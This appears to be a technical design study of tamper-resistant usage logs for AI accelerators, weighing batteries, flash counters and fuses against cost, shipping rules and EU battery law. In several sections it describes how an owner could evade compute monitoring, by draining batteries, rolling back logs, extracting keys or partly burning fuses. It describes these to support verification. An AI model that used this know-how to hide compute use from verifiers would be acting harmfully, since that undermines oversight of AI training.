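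Accelerators are shipped in bulk, so one shipping mistake can affect many of them. If a truck carrying 500 boards gets stuck overnight at −40 °C, the cold could cause as many erasures as a year of battery failures across the whole fleet. New boards have no log to lose, but they would lose the half of each identity key held in battery-backed memory, and someone would have to inspect each board before the verifier certified a new key. A temperature recorder in the crate would help the verifier tell a frozen shipment from an attack, if the owner could not alter its readings.

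Static electricity is a risk whenever someone handles a board. According to Thales' *Replacing the Luna PCIe HSM 7 Battery*, a discharge can in rare cases trigger a tamper event that deletes every key and user role on the card. IBM asks installers to wear a wrist strap or, failing that, to touch the antistatic bag to bare metal for at least two seconds before taking the card out. Following these steps is harder for a crew that installs thousands of boards a week than for someone installing a single card.

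Removing a Luna card from its host computer also counts as tampering. If the customer has turned on "Decommission on Tamper", removal destroys the card's stored keys and roles. This makes sense for a bank, where a card that leaves its server may have been stolen. In a data centre, removal is routine, so an accelerator should record it in the log without erasing its secrets. For the same reason, the alarm should not depend on whether the server's case is open. Thales fits its ProtectServer card with a connector for an external tamper switch, but technicians open a server's lid for every repair, so repairs would cause most of the alarms from a switch fitted there.

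Before sending a board for repair, the owner should close the epoch, if the chip still works well enough to sign a final checkpoint. Thales offers a "Secure Transport Mode" that lets a customer check whether anyone tampered with a card while it was away. The verifier of a usage log needs to know whether either the repair shop or the owner tampered with the board. The battery-held identity secret can show this, as it does when the board is shipped from the factory. If the repair involves opening the barrier, the manufacturer has to load a new identity secret afterwards, and the verifier should record that the serial number now belongs to a rebuilt device.

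When an owner retires a chip, the verifier should ask for a final signed checkpoint or see the chip destroyed. Otherwise the owner could list working accelerators as scrap. Unless those accelerators needed permits to run, they would keep running on their existing log state, and nobody would collect their logs.

### How many restarts to expect

The earlier examples assumed 500 accidental losses a year in a fleet of 100,000. A breakdown by cause shows how much this depends on the design. The rates here are assumptions:

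| Cause | Assumed rate | Restarts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Battery failures | 0.5 percent of devices a year | 500 |
| False alarms | 0.2 percent a year | 200 |
| Board removals that leave the memory without power | 5 percent a year | 5,000 |
| Total with a battery | 5.7 percent a year | 5,700, or about 16 a day |
| Total with no battery | 10 power cycles per device a year | 1,000,000, or about 2,740 a day |

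At the same rates, a bank with 20 devices would have about one restart a year.

The restarts themselves cost little. At five minutes each and $3 per chip-hour, 5,700 restarts a year would cost about $1,400 in lost computing, and a million would cost $250,000. Without batteries, a power cut at the site would cause all 100,000 accelerators to send restart requests at once, totalling 25 megabytes. A verifier that could process 1,000 requests a second would finish in under two minutes.

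Inspections are the main constraint. If each one takes two hours and an inspector works 1,700 hours a year, inspecting a device after every loss would take about seven inspectors for 5,700 losses a year and nearly 1,200 for a million. A fleet without batteries would therefore have to restart almost every device uninspected.

Board removals also weaken the statistical test for deliberate losses. Battery failures happen more or less by chance, so the verifier can predict roughly how many to expect, but the owner decides when to remove a board. If 5,000 removals a year empty the memory, an owner can remove several hundred more boards and attribute those losses to maintenance.

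Both problems largely disappear if the battery is on the same board as the memory and removal does not trigger erasure. The 5,000 removals then cause no state losses, and the fleet needs about 700 restarts a year. That is about two a day, so one inspector could examine every device that needs a restart.

### What large training clusters report

Published failure data give a rough check on these assumptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 accelerators. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware faults caused 78 percent of them. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, with eight per server, would have about 29 interruptions a day. However, the same paper gives one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, for a cluster of about 100,000. *From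 Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites another estimate of one every 30 minutes, or 48 a day.

Only some of these failures would lead a technician to remove an accelerator. In the Meta job, faults in the accelerators' memory, computing circuits or thermal parts caused 214 of 678 interruptions, or about 32 percent. If technicians removed one board for every such fault, a fleet of 100,000 would have 3,300 to 9,200 removals a year. The assumed 5 percent, or 5,000 removals, is within that range.

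The true number could be much lower, because many failures need no repair. For example, an error in an accelerator's memory may end one program but leave the chip usable. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73 percent in a separate study of 256 accelerators. Operators also remove servers from a job as a precaution. *From Detection to Recovery*, which followed 504 of Nvidia's B200 accelerators for 55 days, reports that the number of excluded servers does not match the number of defects.

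But the number could be much higher, because a technician may unplug a whole server to replace one part. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in IBM's Vela clusters, where many failures require repair by the vendor. If that rate applies to servers, and every failed server has to be unplugged, a fleet of 12,500 servers would have between 24,000 and 60,000 accelerators lose power each year. This is up to 12 times the assumed number of board removals, which is another strong reason to keep a battery on every board.

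The assumption of ten power cycles a year looks high. Even if every interruption at Meta's rates had cut power to a whole server, each accelerator would have lost power only 0.8 to 2.3 times a year, so planned maintenance would have to account for the rest of the ten. But even two power cycles a year would cause 200,000 restarts in a fleet without batteries, which is still far too many to inspect.

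### False alarms during a training run

Manufacturers rarely publish false-alarm rates for HSMs or payment terminals, so the 0.2 percent figure is little more than a guess. Meta's data provide a weak check on alarms caused by heat. Cooling faults and thermal parts caused three of the 678 interruptions, which would mean about 50 to 130 such events a year in a fleet of 100,000. If each event set off one alarm, the rate would be 0.05 to 0.13 percent. However, this estimate rests on only three events, and one cooling fault could set off several alarms by overheating all eight accelerators in a server.

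A pilot fleet would give a better estimate of the false-alarm rate. If 5,000 devices had ten false alarms in a year, the true rate would probably be between 0.1 and 0.37 percent per device per year. The pilot should include a summer and a winter, several buildings, and deliberate changes from idle to full load, because the alarms depend on temperature and voltage.

The false-alarm rate matters because an alarm during a training run can stop far more than one accelerator. The chips in a large training job usually work in step, so when one drops out, all the others wait. Salpekar and colleagues found that recovery takes up to ten minutes in a job with about 100,000 accelerators. At $3 per chip-hour, a ten-minute pause costs $50,000, and 200 false alarms a year would cost $10 million if each one interrupted a job that used the whole fleet. The earlier estimate of $14,400 for 100 false alarms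 covered only the time of the directly affected accelerators.

Operators are already reducing this cost for other reasons. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so only the group with the failed chip has to restart. This shortens the pause to three minutes and would reduce the annual cost of the false alarms to about $3 million. The cluster already has a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 a year, so 200 false alarms would add less than 1 percent. An owner could tolerate 200 false alarms a year, but not 2,000.

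The main supply powers the memory while the accelerator is running, so a battery failure rarely interrupts a job but may go unnoticed until the next power cut. In a fleet that nobody checked for a year, 500 devices might lose their logs at once, which would look very suspicious. Thales' ProtectServer card tests its battery every day. The Luna card first gives a warning, then treats a regulated voltage below 2.5 V as tampering and stops working until someone changes the battery. An accelerator should likewise warn both its owner and the verifier before the voltage falls to the level that triggers erasure.

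### Changing the batteries

HSM makers have procedures for changing a battery without losing the memory. For IBM's 4769, a technician takes the card out of the server and connects it by USB cable to a running computer. Once a green light confirms that the card has power, the technician replaces the two coin cells one at a time. A loose cable or a cell inserted the wrong way round can cut the power and permanently disable the card. IBM accepts only one brand of cell because others do not fit the connector.

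The 4758 had four cells in parallel, and IBM's procedure for changing them has 14 steps. The technician first connects a fresh cell in a separate tray, which powers the memory while three of the old cells are replaced. That fresh cell then goes into the last position. IBM's *CRYPBAT*, a page for service staff, warns that one version of the card has four batteries but the replacement kit contains only two, so the technician needs two kits. Thales uses a similar temporary holder for the Luna card and warns that an ordinary AA battery's voltage is too low for the card.

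Suppose a data centre with 100,000 accelerators changes each one's battery every five years. That is 20,000 changes a year, or 55 a day. At 20 minutes each, the changes take about 18 hours of labour a day, enough to occupy two or three technicians every day of the year. At $60 an hour, the labour costs about $400,000 a year, which is small for a fleet worth $3 billion. But if technicians made a mistake in 1 percent of the changes, they would cause 200 state losses a year, as many as the false alarms.

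Operators can avoid this work by using a sealed battery that outlasts the accelerator. Thales says the ProtectServer's ten-year battery should not need replacement during the card's normal life. Data centres usually replace accelerators in less than ten years, often after five or six, so such a battery leaves a comfortable margin if it stays cool.

But some sealed batteries will fail early. If 0.5 percent fail each year, 500 accelerators would lose their backup power. They could keep running on the main supply, but they would lose their logs at every power cut and would have no working sensors while unplugged. Replacing those accelerators would cost $15 million a year, compared with about $10,000 in labour to change 500 replaceable batteries.

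The better choice is a replaceable battery large enough to outlast the accelerator. Technicians would change it only after a warning, so this fleet would need one or two changes a day instead of 55.

Two sockets would make those changes much safer. If either cell can power the memory and sensors alone, a technician can replace the weak one while the other keeps working, without a USB cable or a tray. A diode for each cell stops a failing one from draining the other. If cells fail independently at 0.5 percent a year and technicians replace each failed cell within 30 days, the chance that both cells in a device are dead at once is about four in a million per year, or less than one device a year across the fleet. Heat or a manufacturing defect could still ruin both cells together, so they should come from different production batches.

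### Why storage controllers gave up batteries

Data centres have already replaced batteries in one widely used part, the storage controller, which manages a server's disks. To make writing faster, the controller holds new data in ordinary memory and reports the write as finished before the data reaches the disks. A power cut at that moment would lose the data, so older controllers had a rechargeable battery that kept the memory powered, typically for up to about three days.

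These batteries lost capacity within a few years, and the controller had to discharge and recharge them periodically to measure how much was left. Many controllers stopped using the fast memory during this test, so the disks suddenly became slower. From around 2010, manufacturers replaced the battery with a capacitor and flash memory. When the power fails, the capacitor runs the controller just long enough to copy the data to flash, where it lasts for years without power.

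The main technical reason for the change applies much less to a usage log. A storage controller has to preserve perhaps a gigabyte of dynamic memory, which needs constant refreshing and quickly drains a battery. A non-rechargeable cell can power the sensors and the memory holding a log's state for years, and it needs no capacity tests. Copying the data to flash is harmless in a storage controller because its owner wants to keep the newest data, but the owner of a usage log might prefer an older copy.

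The precedent does show that operators have little patience for batteries that need regular maintenance. They would probably also resist a usage log whose batteries had to be replaced every five years, even though the labour is cheap.

### Lithium cells in transit

Lithium batteries can catch fire, so international transport rules treat them as dangerous goods. Lithium metal cells with no more than 1 gram of lithium are exempt from the strictest requirements. One gram can supply at most about 3,860 mAh, so a 950 mAh coin cell needs at least 0.25 grams and the 1,650 mAh Thales cell at least 0.43 grams. Real cells contain slightly more, but both are well below the limit.

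Cells are easier to ship inside accelerators than loose. Passenger aircraft may carry small lithium metal cells that are part of equipment, but shipments of loose cells have to travel by cargo aircraft, ship or road. Packages that contain only equipment with button cells generally do not need the lithium battery mark. Changing 20,000 batteries a year would require a steady supply of loose cells, while replacing only those that fail would require a few boxes.

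The tamper sensors must stay on during shipping. Air transport rules generally require devices to be protected against being switched on by accident, but they allow small devices such as watches and temperature recorders to stay on if they cannot produce dangerous heat. A circuit that draws 12 microamperes should qualify easily.

Returns for repair are more difficult, because damaged or defective lithium batteries are banned from air transport if they could overheat or catch fire. A technician who suspects such a fault should remove the cell before shipping the board. If the board has two sockets, the remaining cell can keep the memory and sensors powered in transit.

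The standard safety tests for lithium cells include repeated changes between about 72 and −40 °C, so a cell can pass the tests and survive a journey that triggers the accelerator's temperature alarm. Shipping temperature limits therefore have to be based on the whole device rather than the cell alone.

### The EU rule on replaceable batteries

A manufacturer that sells accelerators in the EU may have to make their batteries replaceable anyway. From 18 February 2027, Article 11 of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1542* (2023) requires that end users be able to remove and replace a product's portable batteries at any time during the product's life. They must be able to do this with tools that anyone can buy, or with special tools that come free with the product.

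A battery is "portable" if it is sealed, weighs no more than 5 kilograms, is not designed specifically for industrial use and is not in one of the vehicle categories. The regulation lists button cells among the common formats for general use, so a standard coin cell on an accelerator board very probably counts as portable, even in a data centre. A cell designed specifically for industrial equipment might fall outside Article 11, but a battery that fits more than one category must meet the stricter requirements.

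Article 11 has an exemption for products that need a permanent connection to their battery. Data integrity is one ground for the exemption, but only for products whose main function is to collect and supply data. An accelerator's main function is computing, and the usage log is an extra. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines to facilitate the harmonised application of provisions on the removability* (2025) explicitly exclude from this ground devices that collect data only as an additional feature or through one of their components.

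The same guidelines, however, extend the exemption to batteries whose main function is to power volatile memory or a device's internal clock, and they mention such batteries in processors. They also include payment terminals, which resemble a tamper-protected log more closely. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the exemption covers an accelerator's log battery. This is plausible but risky, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The case would be stronger for a logging module sold as a separate product, because its main function would be collecting data.

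The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 14.7.2026 on supplementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1542* (2026) lets manufacturers of certain products reserve battery changes for independent professionals. These products include some wearable devices, toys, food thermometers and equipment for explosive atmospheres, but not servers, accelerators or HSMs.

The deadline may move for some products. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), its negotiating position from June, would delay Article 11 by 18 months, but only for products that the new exemptions cover. *EU Battery Rules* (Peters, 2026), a statement from a technology trade association, reports that on 1 December the European Parliament's environment committee backed a one-year postponement. The association wanted at least 18 months for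 compact devices. Neither delay is law yet, so accelerator manufacturers should plan for February 2027.

If Article 11 applies, a design like IBM's would have difficulty complying. Under the regulation, a battery counts as replaceable only if the product works as well and as safely with a new one, and an accelerator that loses its identity key during the change fails that test. The regulation also forbids using software to impede replacement with a compatible battery. Firmware that kept a device from working after each battery change until the verifier had signed a restart might break that rule. Manufacturers must also keep spare batteries available for at least five years after they sell the last unit of a model.

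Two standard cells in sockets outside the tamper barrier would meet these requirements without weakening the log. The user could change one cell with an ordinary screwdriver, without a restart, while the other kept the memory powered. Removing both cells from an unplugged accelerator would still erase the memory, so the instructions, which the regulation also requires, should tell users to change one cell at a time.

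## Choosing between a battery, a nonvolatile counter and a mixture

A battery on every accelerator brings replacement rules, shipping restrictions and perhaps 700 log restarts a year in a fleet of 100,000. A designer should therefore check whether a particular log needs one. The main alternatives are a nonvolatile counter and plain SRAM:

| | Battery-backed state | Nonvolatile counter | Plain SRAM |
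|---|---|---|---|
| What survives a power cut | The whole log state, while the battery lasts | The counter, and any keys stored beside it | Nothing |
| Missing final entries | The verifier notices them unless the battery has died | The verifier notices them, even after years without power | After every power cut, the verifier knows only the last checkpoint |
| Secrets in an unpowered device | Sensors still work and trigger erasure | Sensors are off and the keys are still there | No log key to steal, but a permanent identity key is exposed |
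| Write wear | None | About 100,000 writes per flash location, or one fuse per step | None |
| Upkeep | Voltage checks and a few battery changes | Almost none | No parts to maintain, but up to a million restarts a year |
| How it fails | A dead battery or false alarm ends the epoch | The counter wears out, or a badly timed crash locks the device | Accelerators that restart during a verifier outage stay idle |

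A flash counter keeps its value through a year on a shelf without power, so an owner cannot blame a dead battery for missing log entries.

### Flash in the companion chip

The original reason for using a battery was that the accelerator die has nowhere to put flash memory. A companion chip can include flash because older manufacturing processes offer it, so a designer who can add a companion chip with a battery can just as well add one with flash and no battery. The chip could sit under the same mesh, and its flash could hold two copies of the whole log state. This would also avoid the lockouts that a crash can cause when the newest state is on the owner's disk.

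Wear is not much of an obstacle either, because the limit of 100,000 writes applies to each location and the chip can spread its writes. A 4-kilobyte flash page has room for 51 copies of the 80-byte log state before the chip has to erase it. At one entry a second, ten years of logging would produce 315 million entries and wear out 62 pages, or about 250 kilobytes. Old log keys would stay readable until the chip erased their page, which would take less than an hour if it rotated through all 62 pages. An ordinary TPM would not be adequate because, as Parno and colleagues point out, its specification requires only 1,280 bytes of nonvolatile memory and one counter step every five seconds.

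But a chip without power cannot respond to tampering, so the owner can unplug the accelerator, take the companion chip to a laboratory and open it while every sensor is off. Strackx (2014), in *Security Primitives for Protected-Module Architectures*, notes that researchers have demonstrated hardware attacks on TPMs. A PUF cover would reveal the damage only at the next start, and an owner who has copied the keys may never need to start that chip again.

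If the owner wants to hide past use without opening the hardware, a flash counter protects better than battery-backed memory and is also cheaper. Restoring an old disk fails against both. Cutting the power gains the owner almost nothing against flash, but with a battery-backed log the owner can also drain the battery and hide whatever happened since the last checkpoint.

An owner who steals the identity key and the log key can have a program impersonate the accelerator without turning the counter back. To make the accelerator accept the program in place of its companion chip, the owner also needs the key that protects the link between the two chips. At $3 an hour, five years of computing on one accelerator is worth $131,400, compared with $1,500 for the 500 hours hidden by the rollback in the earlier example. If a laboratory could extract the keys for $10,000 per device, extracting them from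 5,600 accelerators would cost $56 million. It would make no sense to spend that much to avoid a small fee, but a state that wanted a secret training run might do so.

The verifier can partly make up for a missing battery by watching for accelerators that stop reporting. If extraction takes two weeks and accelerators normally report every hour, the verifier can inspect any accelerator that hasn't reported for more than a few days. This doesn't help before installation, when nobody expects the accelerator to report and only a battery-powered barrier can show that it is unopened.

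A flash counter therefore seems sufficient against an owner who would cheat only through software, restarts and power cuts. A battery is worth maintaining if the owner might pay for laboratory work on thousands of accelerators.

### Saving a running hash at shutdown

Some designs combine volatile and nonvolatile memory to avoid a nonvolatile write for every entry. Parno and colleagues built one in 2011, called Memoir-Opt. It summarises all past inputs in two values: *n* in the TPM's nonvolatile memory, and *p* in a TPM register that returns to zero at every restart. When a new input *r* arrives, only the register changes:

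*p*′ = *H*(*p* ‖ *H*(*s* ‖ *r*)),

where *s* is a secret that only the protected program knows. Just before shutdown, a save routine combines the two values and writes the result, *H*(*n* ‖ *p*), to nonvolatile memory as the new *n*.

An owner could cut the power before the save. The register would then return to zero while *n* still described the state at the last startup, so a copy of the data from that time would look current. A single guard bit in nonvolatile memory prevents this. The first input after a start sets the bit to 1, and the save routine sets it back to 0. If the system starts with the bit at 1 and the register at zero, the save never happened, and the system does not continue.

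The secret *s* blocks a more careful attack, in which the owner skips the save and then feeds the register the first few inputs of the previous session again. The register would then be nonzero, and its value would match an old copy of the data. The owner cannot work out these inputs because they depend on *s*. A companion chip could do without this secret if only its logging circuit could write to the register.

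Memoir-Opt writes to nonvolatile memory twice per boot, once to set the guard bit and once to save. Parno and colleagues estimate that a TPM's memory would last more than 136 years at one boot a day, compared with 28 hours at one write a second. Avoiding the nonvolatile write on each request gave a modest gain in speed, saving 17 of the 76 milliseconds that their protection added.

The design needs an uninterruptible power supply so that the save routine can still run when the mains fail. Strackx argues that a failure of this supply could allow a rollback. The guard bit seems to prevent this, because a system that missed its save stops instead of accepting an old state. The main drawback is that an honest owner with a faulty power supply also loses the state, and Parno and colleagues provide no outside party that could restart the system.

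A usage log has a verifier for that purpose, so a skipped save would count as a state loss. The power supply can also be much smaller. Parno and colleagues measured nonvolatile writes at 34 to 82 milliseconds. If a companion chip drew 10 milliamperes for 82 milliseconds and tolerated a 1-volt drop, it would need an 820-microfarad capacitor. With this capacitor inside the barrier, an owner could not skip the save just by pulling a plug. But the chip would also have to save the log key, so the key would be in nonvolatile memory whenever the device was unplugged.

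### A saved value that needs no protection

*ICE* (Strackx, Jacobs and Piessens, 2014) also avoids a secure nonvolatile write for each change of state, but it remains secure even if an attacker controls the memory that receives the last-moment save. It is designed for SGX, Intel's system for isolating a program from the rest of the computer. Strackx's thesis contains the full version.

At each start, the program picks a secret random number *n* and stores it in protected nonvolatile memory. It then marks its successive states with

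*g*ᵢ = *H*ᵢ(*n*),

where *H*ᵢ means applying the hash *i* times. For each new state, the program writes an encrypted copy containing *g*ᵢ to the ordinary disk, and then puts *g*ᵢ in a register on the processor. When the power fails, a capacitor supplies enough energy to copy the register to an ordinary memory chip that anyone can read or overwrite.

Suppose the power fails at the 900th state. The owner can now read *g*₉₀₀ from the memory chip. To pass off the disk copy from state 400 as the latest, the owner would need *g*₄₀₀, and calculating it from *g*₉₀₀ would mean reversing the hash 500 times. The owner can hash *g*₉₀₀ to get *g*₉₀₁, but the only copy that could contain that value is one the program was writing when the power failed, and accepting that copy is harmless. If the owner disconnects the capacitor, no mark survives, so the program cannot resume from any state, including an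 old one.

The program has to choose a new *n* after every recovery. Strackx gives the example of a password checker that allows three attempts. If the program reused *n*, an attacker could enter a guess, cut the power after the program had written its disk copy but before it had updated the register, and repeat this for a whole dictionary. All the copies would carry the same mark, so the attacker could test them one at a time without using up the three attempts. In a usage log, reusing *n* would let an owner collect several versions of entry 901 and keep the one that records the least work.

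On a laptop with a solid-state disk, the prototype saved a state in about 15 milliseconds, compared with 82 milliseconds for a write to the TPM. Writing to the disk took more than 97 percent of the time needed to save a state. The prototype had no special register, so it used the small memory that keeps an ordinary PC's clock settings, which normally runs on a coin cell. Strackx and his colleagues also wrote a 37,726-line computer-checked security proof, but it covers only programs that take no outside input. A usage log would need outside input, and they proved that version by hand.

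An accelerator would also have to limit the length of the hash chain, because at startup it has to hash forward from *n* to check the last mark. After 90 days at one entry a second, that takes 7.8 million hashes, or about 13 minutes on a small companion chip that computes 10,000 a second. Starting a new chain every day would reduce the startup check to under nine seconds and add only 365 nonvolatile writes a year.

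Neither Memoir-Opt nor ICE protects its secrets while the chip is unplugged. With ICE, someone who reads *n* from the nonvolatile memory can calculate every mark since the last start and roll the log back to any of those states. Strackx suggests replacing the stored keys with a PUF, and *n* with a PUF whose response the device can change irreversibly, though he describes the second kind as still theoretical. Memoir-Opt and ICE work well in place of a flash counter that would wear out or slow the device down, but they do not replace a battery against laboratory attacks.

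### Where NXP's era bits come from

NXP's SNVS module instead keeps its counter in the battery-powered section. The counter's 16 era bits can prevent old values from recurring after a battery failure only if those bits survive without power.

*An Overview of Trust Features for Securing Embedded Systems* (Bost, 2016) shows that NXP's LS1020 processor has a 48-bit counter in its battery-backed section and the 16 era bits in permanent fuses. The evidence for other NXP models is weaker. In a question on NXP's support forum, *monotonic counter in the iMX6Q*, Socolovsky (2016) reported that the processor's manual describes the bits as typically connected to fuses but does not include them in its list of fuses. A designer should therefore ask NXP about the exact part.

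The hardware does not appear to burn a fuse by itself when the battery fails, but software can detect the failure. Webster (2017), in *SNVS/Tamper questions*, found that disconnecting the coin cell reset the module and set a warning flag. Software could respond to the flag by burning the next era fuse, but the LS1020's layout would make this awkward. The product's manufacturer programs the section containing the era bits during production, with power from an external pin, and can then lock it permanently. Burning an era fuse later would mean leaving the whole section unlocked, including the fuses that control debugging access.

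### Burning one fuse per state loss

An accelerator can use the same idea with a separate bank of fuses that only its logging circuit can burn, either on the accelerator die or in a companion chip. Let *F* be the number of fuses already burned. After a state loss, the restart needs only a few changes:

1. The device includes *F* in its signed restart request.
2. The verifier checks *F* against its records and signs a reply for epoch *F* + 1.
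3. The device accepts the reply only if it names exactly that epoch.
4. The device burns the next fuse and reads it back. If the fuse has not burned properly, the device does no metered work.
5. The device writes the new log state and starts the epoch.

The device burns the fuse just before it opens an epoch. If it burned the fuse when it discovered the loss, an accelerator with a dead battery would use up a fuse every time someone switched it on, even if the verifier never replied.

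This removes several weaknesses of the restart. An old reply identifies an old epoch, so the device rejects it even if a faulty random number generator repeats a number. If an administrator restores an old backup of the verifier's database, *F* shows that later epochs exist. If a reply seems to have gone missing, the verifier can ask for a new request and check whether *F* has gone up. If it has, the device opened the epoch, and the owner has to account for what happened in it. Otherwise, the device never opened it.

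The fuses also make short grace periods possible, because draining the battery no longer erases the record of earlier ones. The device can burn a fuse before it starts a grace period and let the verifier confirm the epoch later. With ten-minute periods, an accelerator with 32 fuses could work for at most 320 minutes in grace periods over its life. For 100,000 accelerators at 2 × 10^15 operations a second, that comes to 3.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over a third of the EU's threshold. That amount could be acceptable at a site where a restart would otherwise wait two days for a courier.

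A burned fuse shows that an epoch existed, but not how much work the accelerator did in it. To limit how much work each loss can hide, the verifier still needs checkpoints, permits or a rule that counts unrecorded time at the maximum rate. Someone who steals the identity key that signs the fuse count can also report any number they like.

The device has to protect the burning step, because an owner could lower the supply voltage at the right moment so that a fuse burns only partly and later reads as unburned. The device should therefore generate the burning voltage internally and, when it reads the fuse back, apply a stricter test than it uses in normal operation.

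### How many fuses a device needs

Counting every log entry with fuses would be impractical. *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) states in its abstract that the theoretical minimum is one changed bit of nonvolatile memory per state update. A log with one entry a second makes 32 million updates a year, and each would use up at least one fuse. Counting only state losses needs very few fuses, because the battery-backed memory keeps track of the entries in between.

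The restart rates assumed for the fleet give an estimate. The last column uses the Poisson distribution again, assuming independent losses, to find the smallest number of fuses with which fewer than one accelerator in 100,000 would run out in six years:

| Design | Expected losses per accelerator in six years | Fuses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Battery on the same board, 0.7 percent a year | 0.042 | 3 |
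| Battery left behind when technicians remove the board, 5.7 percent a year | 0.34 | 5 |
| No battery, two power cycles a year | 12 | 29 |
| No battery, ten power cycles a year | 60 | 96 |

NXP's 16 era bits would therefore be enough for a fleet with batteries if failures were independent. But some accelerators will lose their state many times because of a fault such as a loose battery contact. Thirty-two fuses would leave a wide margin at almost no cost. An accelerator that used all 32 would probably need repair, or its owner would need to be inspected.

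The table also shows that plain SRAM with about 100 fuses is feasible. An accelerator built this way would burn one fuse at each restart and need no battery. The verifier could count its epochs reliably but would not know where each one ended.

Some products already burn fuses in the field. NXP's *Understanding SECO Secure Storage and Non-Volatile Memory Management* (2023) describes a security controller in the i.MX 8 family that burns one fuse for each committed change to its stored keys. When the controller opens the key store, it compares the number saved there with the number of burned fuses. If the saved number is lower, someone has restored an old copy, and the controller refuses it. If the saved number is higher, an earlier update failed to burn its fuse, and the controller burns it then. The chip has 1,620 of these fuses and by default reserves 1,318 for general key storage. A usage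 log that burned one fuse every hour would use up those 1,318 in 55 days.

Two features of that controller would be dangerous in a usage log. When the fuses run out, updates still succeed and return only a special code, which NXP tells programmers they generally should not treat as an error. An owner could use up the fuses on purpose and then roll back the stored data, so a usage log has to stop when the fuses run out. The controller also has a separate service for storing encrypted data, but that service has no rollback protection, so a designer who put the log state there could not rely on the fuse counter to protect it.

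Other chips have similar counters. The i.MX RT700 has two fuse counters for firmware versions, with 64 and 256 levels (NXP, 2026). Texas Instruments' *Hardware Monotonic Counter* describes a 1-kilobyte section of memory that software can write to but never erase, so a count stored there can only move in one direction. The startup code has to make any change before it locks the section, so this method would suit a count of restarts but not a count of log entries.

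### Keeping the count in flash and the keys behind a battery

A companion chip with both flash and battery-backed SRAM can use both to store the log state. The counter, log head and epoch number are not secret, so the chip can keep a copy of them in flash. The log key, the signing key and the battery-held half of the identity key would exist only in the SRAM.

When the battery dies, the device loses its keys but still has a record that the log ended at entry 900, which it can report using the fallback key in its fuses. Draining the battery would then no longer be enough to hide the entries since the last checkpoint. The owner would also have to open the chip while its sensors were dead and change the flash, and would still face an inspection because the identity secret would be gone. Saving the 48 bytes once a second for ten years takes about 150 kilobytes of flash. Alternatively, the chip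 can save them only when the power fails, using a capacitor and a guard bit as Memoir-Opt does.

The device must never restore its log from the flash copy. The copy is evidence for the verifier, who decides how to close the old epoch. This mixture needs more design work than a battery alone and is most useful for accelerators that report rarely. With hourly checkpoints, the flash has little left to preserve.

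### A decision procedure

Four questions settle most of the choice:

1. **What would the owner gain from stolen keys?** Estimate the gain per accelerator, such as unpaid fees or the value of a forbidden training run, and compare it with the cost of opening an unpowered chip. If the gain is clearly smaller, a flash counter in a companion chip is enough. If it is larger, or nobody can estimate the cost of the attack, keep the keys in battery-backed memory.
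2. **How quickly can the verifier answer?** Plain SRAM is reasonable only if the verifier can answer within minutes at any hour and can handle a restart after every power cut. If answers may take days, use a design that rarely loses its state, and add fuses so that a short grace period is safe.
3. **How much could the fleet do between checkpoints?** Multiply the use that one loss can hide, given the longest interval between checkpoints, by the number of losses that the verifier would accept as accidental. If the result is a small fraction of the amount that the rule is meant to control, losing the end of an epoch is tolerable. If not, shorten the interval or keep the count in flash as well.
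4. **How many accelerators can the owner afford to lose?** If the owner accepts that a dead battery ends an accelerator's working life, the whole identity key can go in battery-backed memory, as in IBM's cards. Otherwise, use a key that combines a fuse half with a battery-held half, and plan for about two inspections a day in a fleet of 100,000. If inspectors cannot visit at all, the identity key has to survive without power, and a battery then protects much less.

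The answers lead to different designs in four typical cases:

| Case | Design | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company that reports hourly under a national reporting rule | Flash counter in a companion chip | Laboratory attacks on thousands of chips would cost more than the company could gain |
| A small research cluster that is always online | Plain SRAM, with a fuse burned at each restart | Restarts are few and the verifier answers at once |
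| A treaty member with a large connected data centre | Battery-backed log state, 32 fuses and a combined identity key | A state might pay to extract keys |
| A treaty member with an isolated site that inspectors visit every 90 days | The same, plus a copy of the count in flash and verifier HSMs on site | A single loss could otherwise hide months of use |

The cloud company is the hardest case to judge because it may later supply a state programme, and nobody can add a battery and a live barrier to accelerators already in service. A manufacturer that sells one model to every kind of customer should therefore choose protection suited to the most determined owner it expects. The battery cells cost a few dollars, a small part of the price of a $30,000 accelerator, and customers with less at stake could run the same hardware with fewer inspections.
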